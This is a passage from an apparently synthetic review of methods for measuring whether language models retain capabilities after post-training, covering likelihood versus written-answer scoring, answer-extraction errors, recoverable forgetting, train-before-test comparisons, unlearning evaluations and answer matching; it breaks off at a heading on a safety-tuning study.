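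Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, found a much larger disagreement across 36 instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. For the likelihood score, they appended each candidate answer to the prompt and took the most probable one as the model's choice. For the written scores, they told the models either to reply only with "Final answer:" and a letter, or to end with that line after any reasoning. The table shows the averages.

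| Benchmark | Likelihood | Written answer only | Written answer, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9% | 59.4% | 62.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1% | 38.0% | 44.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 65.0% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.2% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| GPQA | 25.9% | 32.3% | 31.8% |

On MMLU, these models score 19.5 points higher when they write a bare answer than when they are scored by likelihood, and allowing them to reason adds only 2.6 more. Most of the 22.1-point gap therefore seems to come from how the evaluators obtained and compared the likelihoods. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude instead that likelihood scoring severely restricts the models' problem-solving ability, but they don't report whether the likelihoods were corrected for length.

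In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, however, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found almost no gap in average accuracy. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had checked for errors. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, letter scoring gave an average accuracy of 57.8%, while two ways of reading the written answers gave 57.7% and 58.0%. With five worked examples, letter scoring gave 60.5%, against 60.3% and 60.7% for the written answers. The size of the gap therefore depends on the prompt and on which likelihoods the evaluator compares, and likelihood scoring need not produce a 20-point gap.

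### Reasoning before the answer

Likelihood scoring usually looks up the probability of an answer a immediately after the question q. A model that writes out its reasoning r first reaches the same answer with probability

P_written(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

This averages over everything the model might write before answering, and it can differ greatly from P(a | q), the probability of answering a immediately.

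Suppose a physics problem takes two steps. If the model must answer immediately, it gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.35, so letter scoring counts its answer as wrong. If it reasons first, its reasoning is sound 80% of the time. It picks the right option with probability 0.95 after sound reasoning and 0.10 after faulty reasoning, so its written answer is right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

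Now suppose further training damages the reasoning, so that only 40% of it is sound. The written answer is now right with probability 0.44, but the probabilities of an immediate answer may be unchanged, in which case a likelihood score would miss the loss. The score could also fall when the written answers have not got worse, because reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer after the reasoning does not directly train a model to keep its immediate guesses accurate.

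How much written reasoning improves accuracy depends on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic problems from 65.4% to 89.6%, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on spotting anachronisms. Molfese and colleagues found a similar difference between subjects in MMLU-Redux. On science and mathematics questions, the models they tested averaged 43.6% when they had to answer in a fixed format and 47.2% when told to reason. On humanities questions, the average was 55.0% either way. An immediate answer is therefore a fairer test of recalled facts than of calculation or logic.

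A model asked to write only its answer may not give it immediately. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared three conditions on problems that mostly have free-form answers: asking models to reason step by step, asking for the final answer without any working, and forcing an immediate answer by writing the answer's opening words and letting the model generate at most 16 more tokens.

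When asked for the answer alone, 29 open-weight models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of competition mathematics problems. A judge model found reasoning in 68% of a sample of these longer replies. The longer replies were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. The researchers ran Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, with its reasoning mode off. Step-by-step reasoning appeared to improve its accuracy by 16.0 points over its forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the replies it wrote when asked for the answer alone.

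Given the same request, a base model may therefore recall an answer while its post-trained version works it out. The written score could then rise or hold steady even if immediate recall got worse. Some models in the "written answer only" column of the table above may also have reasoned despite the instruction. If so, reasoning explains more than 2.6 points of the gap there.

Examples in the prompt can change this behaviour too. On school mathematics problems, five examples that showed only the answers cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. Average accuracy fell by 5.67 points when Ariel and colleagues asked for the answer, but rose by 2.87 points when they forced it. An evaluator who adds such examples to help a base model with the format may also stop the post-trained model from reasoning. Likelihood scoring has an advantage here because neither model can reason before the scored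 position.

### Errors in generated-answer scores

Generated answers show more of what a model can do than likelihood scores do, but the evaluator has to let the model finish and then identify its answer, and either step can go badly wrong.

Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems, varying only the limit on reply length. With a limit of eight tokens, accuracy was 0.08% (one correct answer). Accuracy rose to 51.55% at 256 tokens, with 59.2% of replies still incomplete, and to 93.18% at 1,024 tokens, with only 0.2% incomplete. With the model's reasoning mode on, a 256-token limit cut off every reply, and accuracy was 8.4%. If post-training makes replies longer, a fixed limit can therefore cause a very large drop in accuracy even when the model's ability has not declined.

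In another test, he kept the model's replies fixed and changed only the rule for extracting the answer. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "the answer is" or a closing equation, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up intermediate results.

The software that runs a model can also affect its scores. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's scores on the same kind of problem differed by up to 16.6 points across five such programs.

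Multiple-choice answers should be easier to extract, since there are only a few options. To test this, Molfese and colleagues had four people read 1,000 replies and record which option each model had chosen, if any. The table compares their readings with those of three automatic methods. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two readings always match and 0 when they match no more often than they would by chance. xFinder-Llama is an 8-billion-parameter language model specialised for extracting answers.

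| Method | No format required | Told to reason | Fixed format | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.75 | Not applicable | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pattern matching | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| xFinder-Llama | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

All three methods worked best when the prompt controlled the format. When the models could reason freely, their accuracy on science and mathematics improved, but their answers became harder to extract. Pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of the replies that contained requested reasoning, compared with 0.6% of fixed-format replies.

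xFinder had a subtler weakness. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option but whose conclusion named another, and 1,000 that argued for several options. People would mark these as having no valid answer. xFinder-Llama did so for only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second.

The extractor sometimes solved the question itself. Given deliberately ambiguous replies to ARC questions, it assigned an option to 67.6% of them under one prompt, and 82.3% of those options were correct. This is particularly a problem in a retention test, because if post-training left a model unable to settle on an answer, an extractor like this could supply the right one and hide the loss.

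Strict pattern matching can produce the opposite error. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used it to grade multiple-choice answers, Qwen3 32B scored 23.8 points lower than when a language model judged whether its answers were right, while Gemma 3 4B's score did not drop. The language model's judgments agreed with those of human graders 97.5% of the time. Nearly all of Qwen3 32B's shortfall came from replies in which the pattern found an answer but failed to match it to the key. The grading rule alone moved Qwen3 32B down about 18 places among the 36 models, so a generated-answer score can be as misleading as the likelihood scores in the same paper.

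Base models are especially hard to grade on written answers. In Qin and colleagues' results, OLMo-2-7B scored 1.67% on written answers to SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, mostly with ten options. Guessing would score about 10%, so the grading software probably found no usable answer in most replies. If post-training taught such a model to finish with a clear answer, its score would jump without any gain in knowledge.

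Prompts can also put the tuned model at a disadvantage. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report that base models beat their tuned versions on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for reasoning but gave no examples. The gap reached 32.67 points for Llama 3 70B. With worked examples, the tuned models caught up or moved ahead. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that the tuned models depend on particular prompts instead of reasoning robustly. But the recovery also shows that the test without examples greatly exaggerated any loss of mathematical ability.

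### Separating scoring artefacts from real differences

An evaluator can narrow down the cause of a disagreement by scoring both checkpoints on the same questions in three ways: by the likelihood of each answer letter, by the answer the model writes immediately after a supplied opening, and by the answer it writes when allowed to reason first. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results.

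| Change after post-training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the letter score falls | A scoring artefact, such as a letter position that no longer suits the model |
| Both immediate scores fall, but the reasoned score holds | A real decline in immediate answering, which reasoning makes up for |
| Only the reasoned score falls | An artefact if the replies are incomplete or contain right answers that the grader missed, and otherwise a real decline in reasoning |
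| All three scores fall | Probably a real loss, unless the prompts no longer get the model to show what it can do |

These explanations depend on both checkpoints putting high total probability on the answer letters, almost no replies reaching the length limit, and people reading a sample of the replies, including some that the software marked wrong. Without those checks, a single formatting problem could lower both scores and be mistaken for independent confirmation of a loss of capability.

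By this test, most of the MMLU gap in *BERT-as-a-Judge* looks like an artefact, because the same models did far better when they wrote a bare answer. The gains from reasoning on logic problems reflect a real ability that immediate scores don't measure. The 95-model study falls in between, because choosing the right option when asked is a useful skill, and a tuned model that does it better has improved, but it may not know more than its base model.

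## Lost capability and capability the test fails to elicit

A model's letter score, immediate written answers and reasoned answers can all get worse together because post-training changed how it responds to the prompt. A fall in score can come from any of three states:

- The capability is gone.
- The model still has the capability, but the prompt no longer brings it out.
- The model shows the capability, but in a form that the scorer misses, such as a full sentence where the software expects a letter.

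Suppose a base model scores 70% on 1,000 medical questions with four options each, and two post-trained versions of it each score 45%. The evaluator reads a sample of replies from each version and finds no right answers that the software marked wrong, so scoring errors don't explain the drop. The evaluator then adds ten solved questions about football and cooking to the prompt, in the same lettered format. One version rises to 69% and the other stays at 45%.

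Ten questions about football and cookery can't teach a model the answers to 240 medical questions, so the version that recovered must have kept most of its medical knowledge. The other version has probably lost some, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because different examples or a little training might have brought the knowledge back. The evidence of a loss would be stronger if more varied attempts to recover the knowledge also failed.

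A developer could fix the first version with a better prompt, but the second would need retraining. With the ordinary prompt, both versions are equally bad at medicine. So the first version has retained its capability, but that does not mean users get answers as good as before.

### Forgetting that later training reverses

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) explained some forgetting as a change in which task a model infers from its prompt. On this view, a model fine-tuned on one kind of task may treat other prompts as requests for that task too. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

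*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on invented facts, so the researchers controlled exactly what the model had seen. They pretrained a model on short biographies of 100,000 fictional people, with details such as birthday, university and employer. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and finally about 20,000 new people.

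Within the first 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves didn't overlap, so a model that had lost the tested facts would have scored close to zero. Accuracy on the second half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of training. The true loss was therefore about four points, compared with the loss of about eighty measured by the ordinary test. The retrained models had to get the whole answer right, while the ordinary test checked only the first token, so the comparison if anything understates the recovery.

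The retraining used half the questions about 100,000 people, so it was not light. The result shows that the model still stored the facts, but it doesn't show that a better prompt would have brought them out.

Zheng and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where task alignment is the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. Multiplication would fit their results better than addition, because the model scored about 10% while it still had almost all its knowledge.

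They also saw reversals in real models. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, its accuracy on some tasks fell, occasionally to zero, and rebounded during later training. In another experiment, fine-tuning lowered a chat model's safety score to 0%, and ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because refusing is simple enough that ten examples might teach it from scratch, whereas biographies can't teach a model the birthdays of people they don't mention.

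Palit and colleagues found forgetting that partly reversed without retraining on the old material. They pretrained a small model on facts about two groups of fictional people. They split the possible answers to each question, such as home towns, into halves and assigned one half to each group. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Accuracy on the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly.

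The explanation lies in the logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities. For each old fact, the researchers split the change in its logits since the start of the new training into two parts:

z(t) − z(0) = c(t) + v(t)

Here c is the average change over all the old facts of the same type, and v is the part specific to one fact. Early training pushed the model towards the half of the answers that the new facts used, and c captured that push. When the researchers subtracted c, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. During the collapse the model temporarily failed to access the old facts, whereas the slow decline came from lasting damage to individual facts.

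A shared push like this can make a multiple-choice score depend on which wrong options the test lists. Suppose a person's home town is Lyon, and the model gives Lyon a logit of 6, Turin 4 and Osaka 3. Lyon and Turin are in one half of the possible answers, and Osaka is in the other. Training on new people raises the logit of every town in Osaka's half by 5, so Osaka now has 8 and the model gives it when asked to name the town. The model would still choose correctly on a test that offers only Lyon and Turin, but not if Osaka were also an option. In a simplified version of their model, Palit and colleagues found that most of the hidden facts still ranked first among the answers in their own half, even at the lowest point of the collapse.

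They then tracked 422 real facts that OLMo 2 1B knew. Training on invented people with randomly chosen attributes produced the same collapse and recovery. Training on real products and their manufacturers produced a collapse that did not reverse during training. But cancelling one component of each weight change restored most of the old facts, while cancelling a random component of the same size had no effect. A capability can therefore stay hidden for an entire training run.

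Unlike most post-training, both studies added new facts to a model, and Palit and colleagues chose facts whose answers didn't overlap with the old answers. When the new answers in their small model came from both halves, they saw only slow, steady forgetting. The experiments show that a large fall in accuracy can come almost entirely from a model failing to access knowledge it still has, but not how often this happens when developers turn a base model into an assistant.

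### Weakening instruction tuning

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, studied ordinary instruction-tuned models. They averaged the weights of each base model and its tuned version:

W(λ) = (1 − λ) W_base + λ W_tuned

A λ of 0 gives the base model and a λ of 1 gives the fully tuned one. The experiment tested nine evenly spaced values on 18 open-weight models, using 21 language tasks with worked examples in the prompt. The best result always came from a λ below 1, and for 17 of the 18 models the best mixture beat both the base model and the tuned one.

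| Model | Base | Fully tuned | Best mixture | λ of best mixture | Change in AlpacaEval win rate from fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks a model's replies to open-ended requests over a reference model's. Weakening the tuning of Llama 2 70B raised its score on the language tasks by five points, but made it lose many AlpacaEval comparisons it would otherwise have won.

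The experiment can't establish that instruction tuning hid knowledge and that weakening the tuning brought it back, though that is a natural reading. The averaging also restores some of the base model's weights, which might restore a fact that tuning had erased. İrsoy and colleagues suggest another possibility, that tuning makes models wordy, which hurts them on tasks that need short, exact answers.

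The gains over the better of the two original models were also small, at most 2.5 points. Choosing the best of nine mixtures on the same tasks used to measure the gain somewhat inflates it. When a task had several prompts or scoring methods, İrsoy and colleagues kept the highest score, so two mixtures' scores on the same task may come from different prompts or methods.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, provide broader evidence that tuning builds on abilities the base model already has. They instruction-tuned 90 models and found that the tuned models' performance across tasks correlated significantly with that of their base models when the base models were given worked examples. But this is weak evidence that tuning preserves those abilities, because the correlation could be perfect even if tuning lowered a model's score by five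 points on every task.

### Training both checkpoints before the test

An evaluator can reduce differences in access by giving both checkpoints the same short training on the test's task and then comparing their scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, developed this approach to compare 56 base models from before and after November 2023. They modelled accuracy as

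accuracy = α max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r

where C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c₀ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is chance accuracy. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the gap between newer and older models that used the same amount of computation.

For the multiple-choice benchmarks, every model was trained on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, the training data was about 600,000 mathematics examples. The table gives θ in percentage points.

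| Benchmark and format | Gap before equal training | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered options | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, answer text | 0.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, answer text | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, answer text | 1.2 | – |
| GSM8K, written answer | 19.1 | 0.5 |

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, newer models led clearly only when the prompt listed lettered options, which suggests that they were better at answering such questions but didn't know more. The researchers also checked whether training all the compared models on the task removes an advantage that comes from task training. They first gave task training to copies of the older models, which raised their MMLU accuracy by 8.6 points over the untrained originals. Training both groups on the task then cut the gap to 0.6 points.

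For a retention test, the two groups are the base model and its post-trained version. Suppose the base model scores 70% and the post-trained model 60%, but after identical training they score 74% and 73%. Most of the ten-point drop came from the test failing to elicit capability the post-trained model still had. The method can also reveal a loss that doesn't show in the ordinary scores. If both models start at 60%, and identical training raises the base model to 70% but the post-trained one only to 66%, post-training had probably improved the model's handling of the format while damaging something else.

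Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 base and instruction-tuned models the same training before testing them on 24 benchmarks, 22 of them scored by likelihood. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76 (Kendall's τ).

In their question-answering rankings before the extra training, Gemma 2 9B ranked first and its tuned version 17th, while Qwen 2.5 14B ranked second and its tuned version 24th. Afterwards, the Gemma models ranked first and second and the Qwen models third and fourth, so much of the apparent damage from tuning had disappeared. Llama 3 8B and its tuned version also moved closer together, from third and 15th to fifth and ninth. Ranks are a coarse measure, and models ranked next to each other can still differ by a few points.

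### When the extra training could teach the capability

The main objection to this method is that the extra training might teach the capability the evaluator wants to measure. If post-training had erased a model's knowledge of chemistry and the extra training taught it chemistry again, the two checkpoints would get the same score and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that nothing had been lost.

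The best way to rule out relearning is a control that uses the test's format but unrelated material. To test chemistry, the evaluator would train both checkpoints on lettered questions about sport or films. If the post-trained model then catches up with its base, the training can't have supplied the missing chemistry. If it catches up only after training on chemistry questions, relearning remains a possible explanation. Zheng and colleagues' recovery test uses the same logic, since questions about one half of the people contain no answers about the other half.

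The MMLU result partly meets this standard. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that MMLU's extra training questions are largely about reading comprehension, so they could hardly teach law, medicine and the other subjects on the test. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics examples could well improve a model's mathematical ability. Unrelated training material is also harder to find for a skill than for a body of facts, because almost any exercise that shows the required format also gives practice in the skill.

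Zhang and colleagues found that, among base models, perplexity before the extra training predicted benchmark scores after it. The final scores therefore reflected differences that existed beforehand, and are unlikely to come only from what the training taught. However, a model that starts out better may also learn more from the same training.

Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. In the second stage, the model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

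In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel applied their training to both the base model and the fine-tuned versions, the average gap almost disappeared, although a model trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead. The 27-point gap came largely from the original papers, whose test set-ups may have differed, so the extra training may not explain the whole change.

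Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the MATH500 questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models had not merely adapted to particular questions. The check doesn't rule out a general improvement in mathematics, which would also carry over to new questions. The results show that the base model could reach almost the same accuracy with little outside information, but they don't prove that it had the full ability before the extra training began.

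### Unlearning as a test case

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Developers often test it with multiple-choice questions and treat accuracy near chance as a sign of success. This is the same inference as taking a lower score as proof of forgetting, except that in unlearning the loss is intended. A model that has lost the knowledge will score near 25% on four-option questions, but so will one that always picks D or can no longer produce sensible text.

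*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve unlearning methods using WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. It measured both multiple-choice accuracy and an entailment score, the share of the models' written answers from which a separate language model could infer the reference answer.

Two unlearning methods left Llama 3 8B Instruct with almost the same multiple-choice accuracy. It was 28% after negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the unwanted text less probable, and 27% after representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disrupts the model's internal representation of that text. The entailment score for written answers was 0.70 for the original model, 0.02 after NPO and 0.16 after RMU. The RMU model's written answers therefore still contained some of the knowledge that appeared lost based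 on its multiple-choice score.

NPO's lower entailment score doesn't prove that it removed more knowledge, because the model may have lost only the ability to express it. In one example, the NPO model responded to a question by repeating a meaningless string. Fan and colleagues found that it gave all four answer letters similarly low logits and tokens from malformed text much higher ones. This problem wasn't visible in the accuracy score, but it would have been visible in M, the total probability of the letters.

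A further comparison, on Qwen2.5 14B, shows how badly multiple-choice scores can misjudge the abilities that unlearning is supposed to preserve.

| Measure | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice (lower means more forgotten) | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, entailment of written answers (lower means more forgotten) | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA, multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
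| GSM8K, written answers | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval, written answers | 14% | 45% |

The two models are within four points of each other on MMLU and two on MathQA, but 90 points apart on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written answer. The NPO model may still have some mathematical knowledge that its damaged writing can't convey, so even a score of zero doesn't show whether the knowledge is lost or the test fails to elicit it. Fan and colleagues tested only these two methods on Qwen and relied on automatic grading throughout. This one case still shows that a model can score 72% on MMLU without being able to write out a correct answer to any of the GSM8K problems.

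## Capabilities that multiple-choice scores do not cover

The gap between the unlearned Qwen model's MMLU and GSM8K scores is an extreme case, because its training had wrecked its ability to write. Ordinary post-training is less destructive but can produce a similar gap. Even when the scoring works as intended, a score can fail to reflect a loss because the test doesn't require the ability that declined. This is a problem for the second premise of the retention argument, that the score tracks the capability.

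### Recognising an answer and producing one

A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer along with some wrong ones, while a user's question normally comes without options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat producing a correct answer and recognising one as different tasks. The model has to find the answer among all the texts it could write in the first task, but only has to tell it apart from a few wrong ones in the second. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra after ruling out Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

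The options can also reveal the answer. To measure how much they reveal, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and GPT-4 Turbo generated the extra wrong ones. The extra options lowered the score for guessing but made the right option easier to spot by its wording. Cleaning up a benchmark doesn't necessarily help either. Options-only accuracy was 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag chosen to reduce such problems.

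These figures show that the options contain clues, but they don't show that models normally use them. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that is also given the question may not use the clues.

In a retention test, clues and elimination matter because they can lead a model to the right option after it has lost the ability to produce the answer. Suppose post-training removes that ability on a share d of the questions, all of which the model used to get right. If it still picks the right option on those questions with probability g, its score falls by

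drop = d × (1 − g)

If a model loses the ability to produce the answers to 10% of the questions, the drop in its multiple-choice score depends on how often it can still pick the right option. The score falls by 7.5 points if the model has to guess among four options on those questions, by 4 points if elimination and clues let it pick correctly 60% of the time, and by only 1 point if it still recognises 90% of the answers. An evaluator would probably dismiss a 1-point drop as noise.

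### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the tested model gets the question without options and writes an answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer.

They first tried this on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, because software can check those answers reliably. For each grading method, they measured how well its verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B matched the software's, using Scott's π, a measure on the same scale as Cohen's kappa:

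π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of problems on which the two verdicts agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance.

| Method | Agreement with the software (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer-text scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grading without the reference answer | 0.72 |
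| Qwen3 1.7B matching against the reference answer | 0.97 |

With all the options shown, 85% of the errors were false positives, in which the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model could solve.

The π of 0.07 means that the problems marked right had almost nothing to do with the ones the model could solve. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this may be because answer-text scoring prevents the model from working through a problem, so the result may be weaker evidence against likelihood scoring than it appears. The agreement could be much better on questions of fact.

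Two of the researchers also hand-graded written answers from four leading models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. They graded about 800 answers for each benchmark. Recent models used as matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores agreed with the human graders much less.

Removing the options lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20% across the models tested. The models could reason in both formats, so the ability to reason doesn't explain this gap. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often solved a multiple-choice question as if it had no options, then tried again if their answer wasn't listed. The models could therefore use the options to detect some mistakes, but a user's question wouldn't come with options.

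Changing the format also changed the ranking of the 17 models compared. GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, moved down. The ranking of two checkpoints of the same model could change in the same way.

Answer matching also has limits. Many questions make no sense without their options, and others have several right answers. Removing both kinds cut the benchmarks by more than half and shifted MMLU-Pro away from law, psychology and history. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague answers or answers that name several possibilities. If post-training taught a model to give such answers, its score could rise without a gain in knowledge.

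### Factual recall in a base model and its tuned version

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* describes an entry to a 2026 competition that tested models' recall of facts from memory. Given a subject and a relation, such as a company and the stock exchanges that list it, a model had to name every correct answer, or none if there wasn't one. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers that it named.

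The entry used the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which completed unfinished statements. The paper compares it with the instruction-tuned version, which answered questions through its chat interface.

| Relation | Tuned version, chat | Base version, completion |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a place | 0.617 | 0.820 |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 |
| Stock exchange listings | 0.784 | 0.872 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 |
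| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 |
| Neighbouring countries | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| All questions | 0.568 | 0.684 |

The base model scored higher than the tuned model on every relation, and by 0.116 overall, but the two set-ups differed in more than the training. The base model's prompt contained a few completed examples, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", and the model continued the pattern 64 to 256 times per question. The system kept the answers that recurred often enough. The tuned model was given instructions, examples and varied hints on how to approach the question. It then judged each proposed answer with a yes or no, and a statistical model combined those judgements with other signals to choose the final list.

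An appendix compares the models more fairly by running the completion system on the base and tuned versions of four models. Tuning lowered the score by 0.085 for both Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B, by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and not at all for Gemma 2 27B. So for Gemma 3 27B, about three quarters of the 0.116 gap came from the weights, and the rest came from the interface and other differences between the systems. The 0.085 may still overstate the loss, because completion prompts favour base models and other prompts might have recovered some of the missing answers.

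The paper reports no multiple-choice scores for these models, so it can't show that a multiple-choice test would have missed the loss, but such a test could have. The competition accepted an area only if it was within 5% of the reference figure. A tuned model that gave Lake Victoria's area as "about 60,000 square kilometres" would fail, but it could easily choose 68,800 from a list that also offered 536, 6,900 and 400,000.

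The tuned system's own yes-or-no judgements also suggest that the ability to recognise right answers can differ from the ability to produce them. On award winners, the judgements separated right candidates from wrong ones well (AUC 0.931), although the system was poor at listing the winners. On neighbouring countries, the AUC was 0.450, slightly worse than guessing, even though the system's lists were nearly perfect. The second figure may be unreliable, since such good lists would leave few wrong candidates to reject.

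### What CapTrack finds beyond knowledge tests

*CapTrack* tests for losses across a much wider range of behaviour. Its CAN group covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning, reading and multilingual tasks. WILL covers what it does by default, such as how readily and at what length it answers. HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, for example by producing valid structured output, using tools or keeping to a request over several turns.

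The study further trained seven instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on general data mixed with either legal or medical data. Changes are percentages of the starting score, so a 10% fall from 80 leaves 72.

Post-training can weaken capabilities that a narrow set of benchmarks does not test. After training on legal data, Qwen3-Next 80B scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tasks. An evaluator who checked only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have concluded that the model had kept its general capabilities.

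The reason MMLU-Pro did not detect the loss is less clear, because the multilingual tasks differed from it in language, subject and format. They were school mathematics problems in ten languages and reading questions in six, and both required written answers. A multiple-choice test in those languages might have detected the decline, in which case the problem was testing only in English.

CapTrack's multiple-choice tests are MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and LongBench-V2. It scores them by extracting the chosen option from the model's written reply, using a language model if the reply doesn't follow the format. The study is therefore evidence about what multiple-choice questions cover, but it doesn't test likelihood scoring.

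Most of these tests belong to the CAN group, and many of the large changes were outside it. Supervised fine-tuning on the legal data lowered the Llama models' average by 13.5% on instruction following and 16.6% on multi-turn consistency. Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3%, mainly because of mathematics and code, where the models had to write out their answers. With data size, subject mix and training settings matched, the average decline was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning.

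Some of the declines reported in CapTrack are changes in default behaviour rather than lost capabilities. Its definition of forgetting includes harmful changes of this kind, and its measures count shorter replies as a decline. For example, the Gemma models' verbosity score fell by 39.3% after supervised fine-tuning on legal data. CapTrack acknowledges that such changes can be good or bad depending on the use. For a claim about capability, the losses in multilingual tasks, mathematics and multi-turn consistency matter far more than changes in the length or formatting of replies.

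### The Egida safety-tuning study

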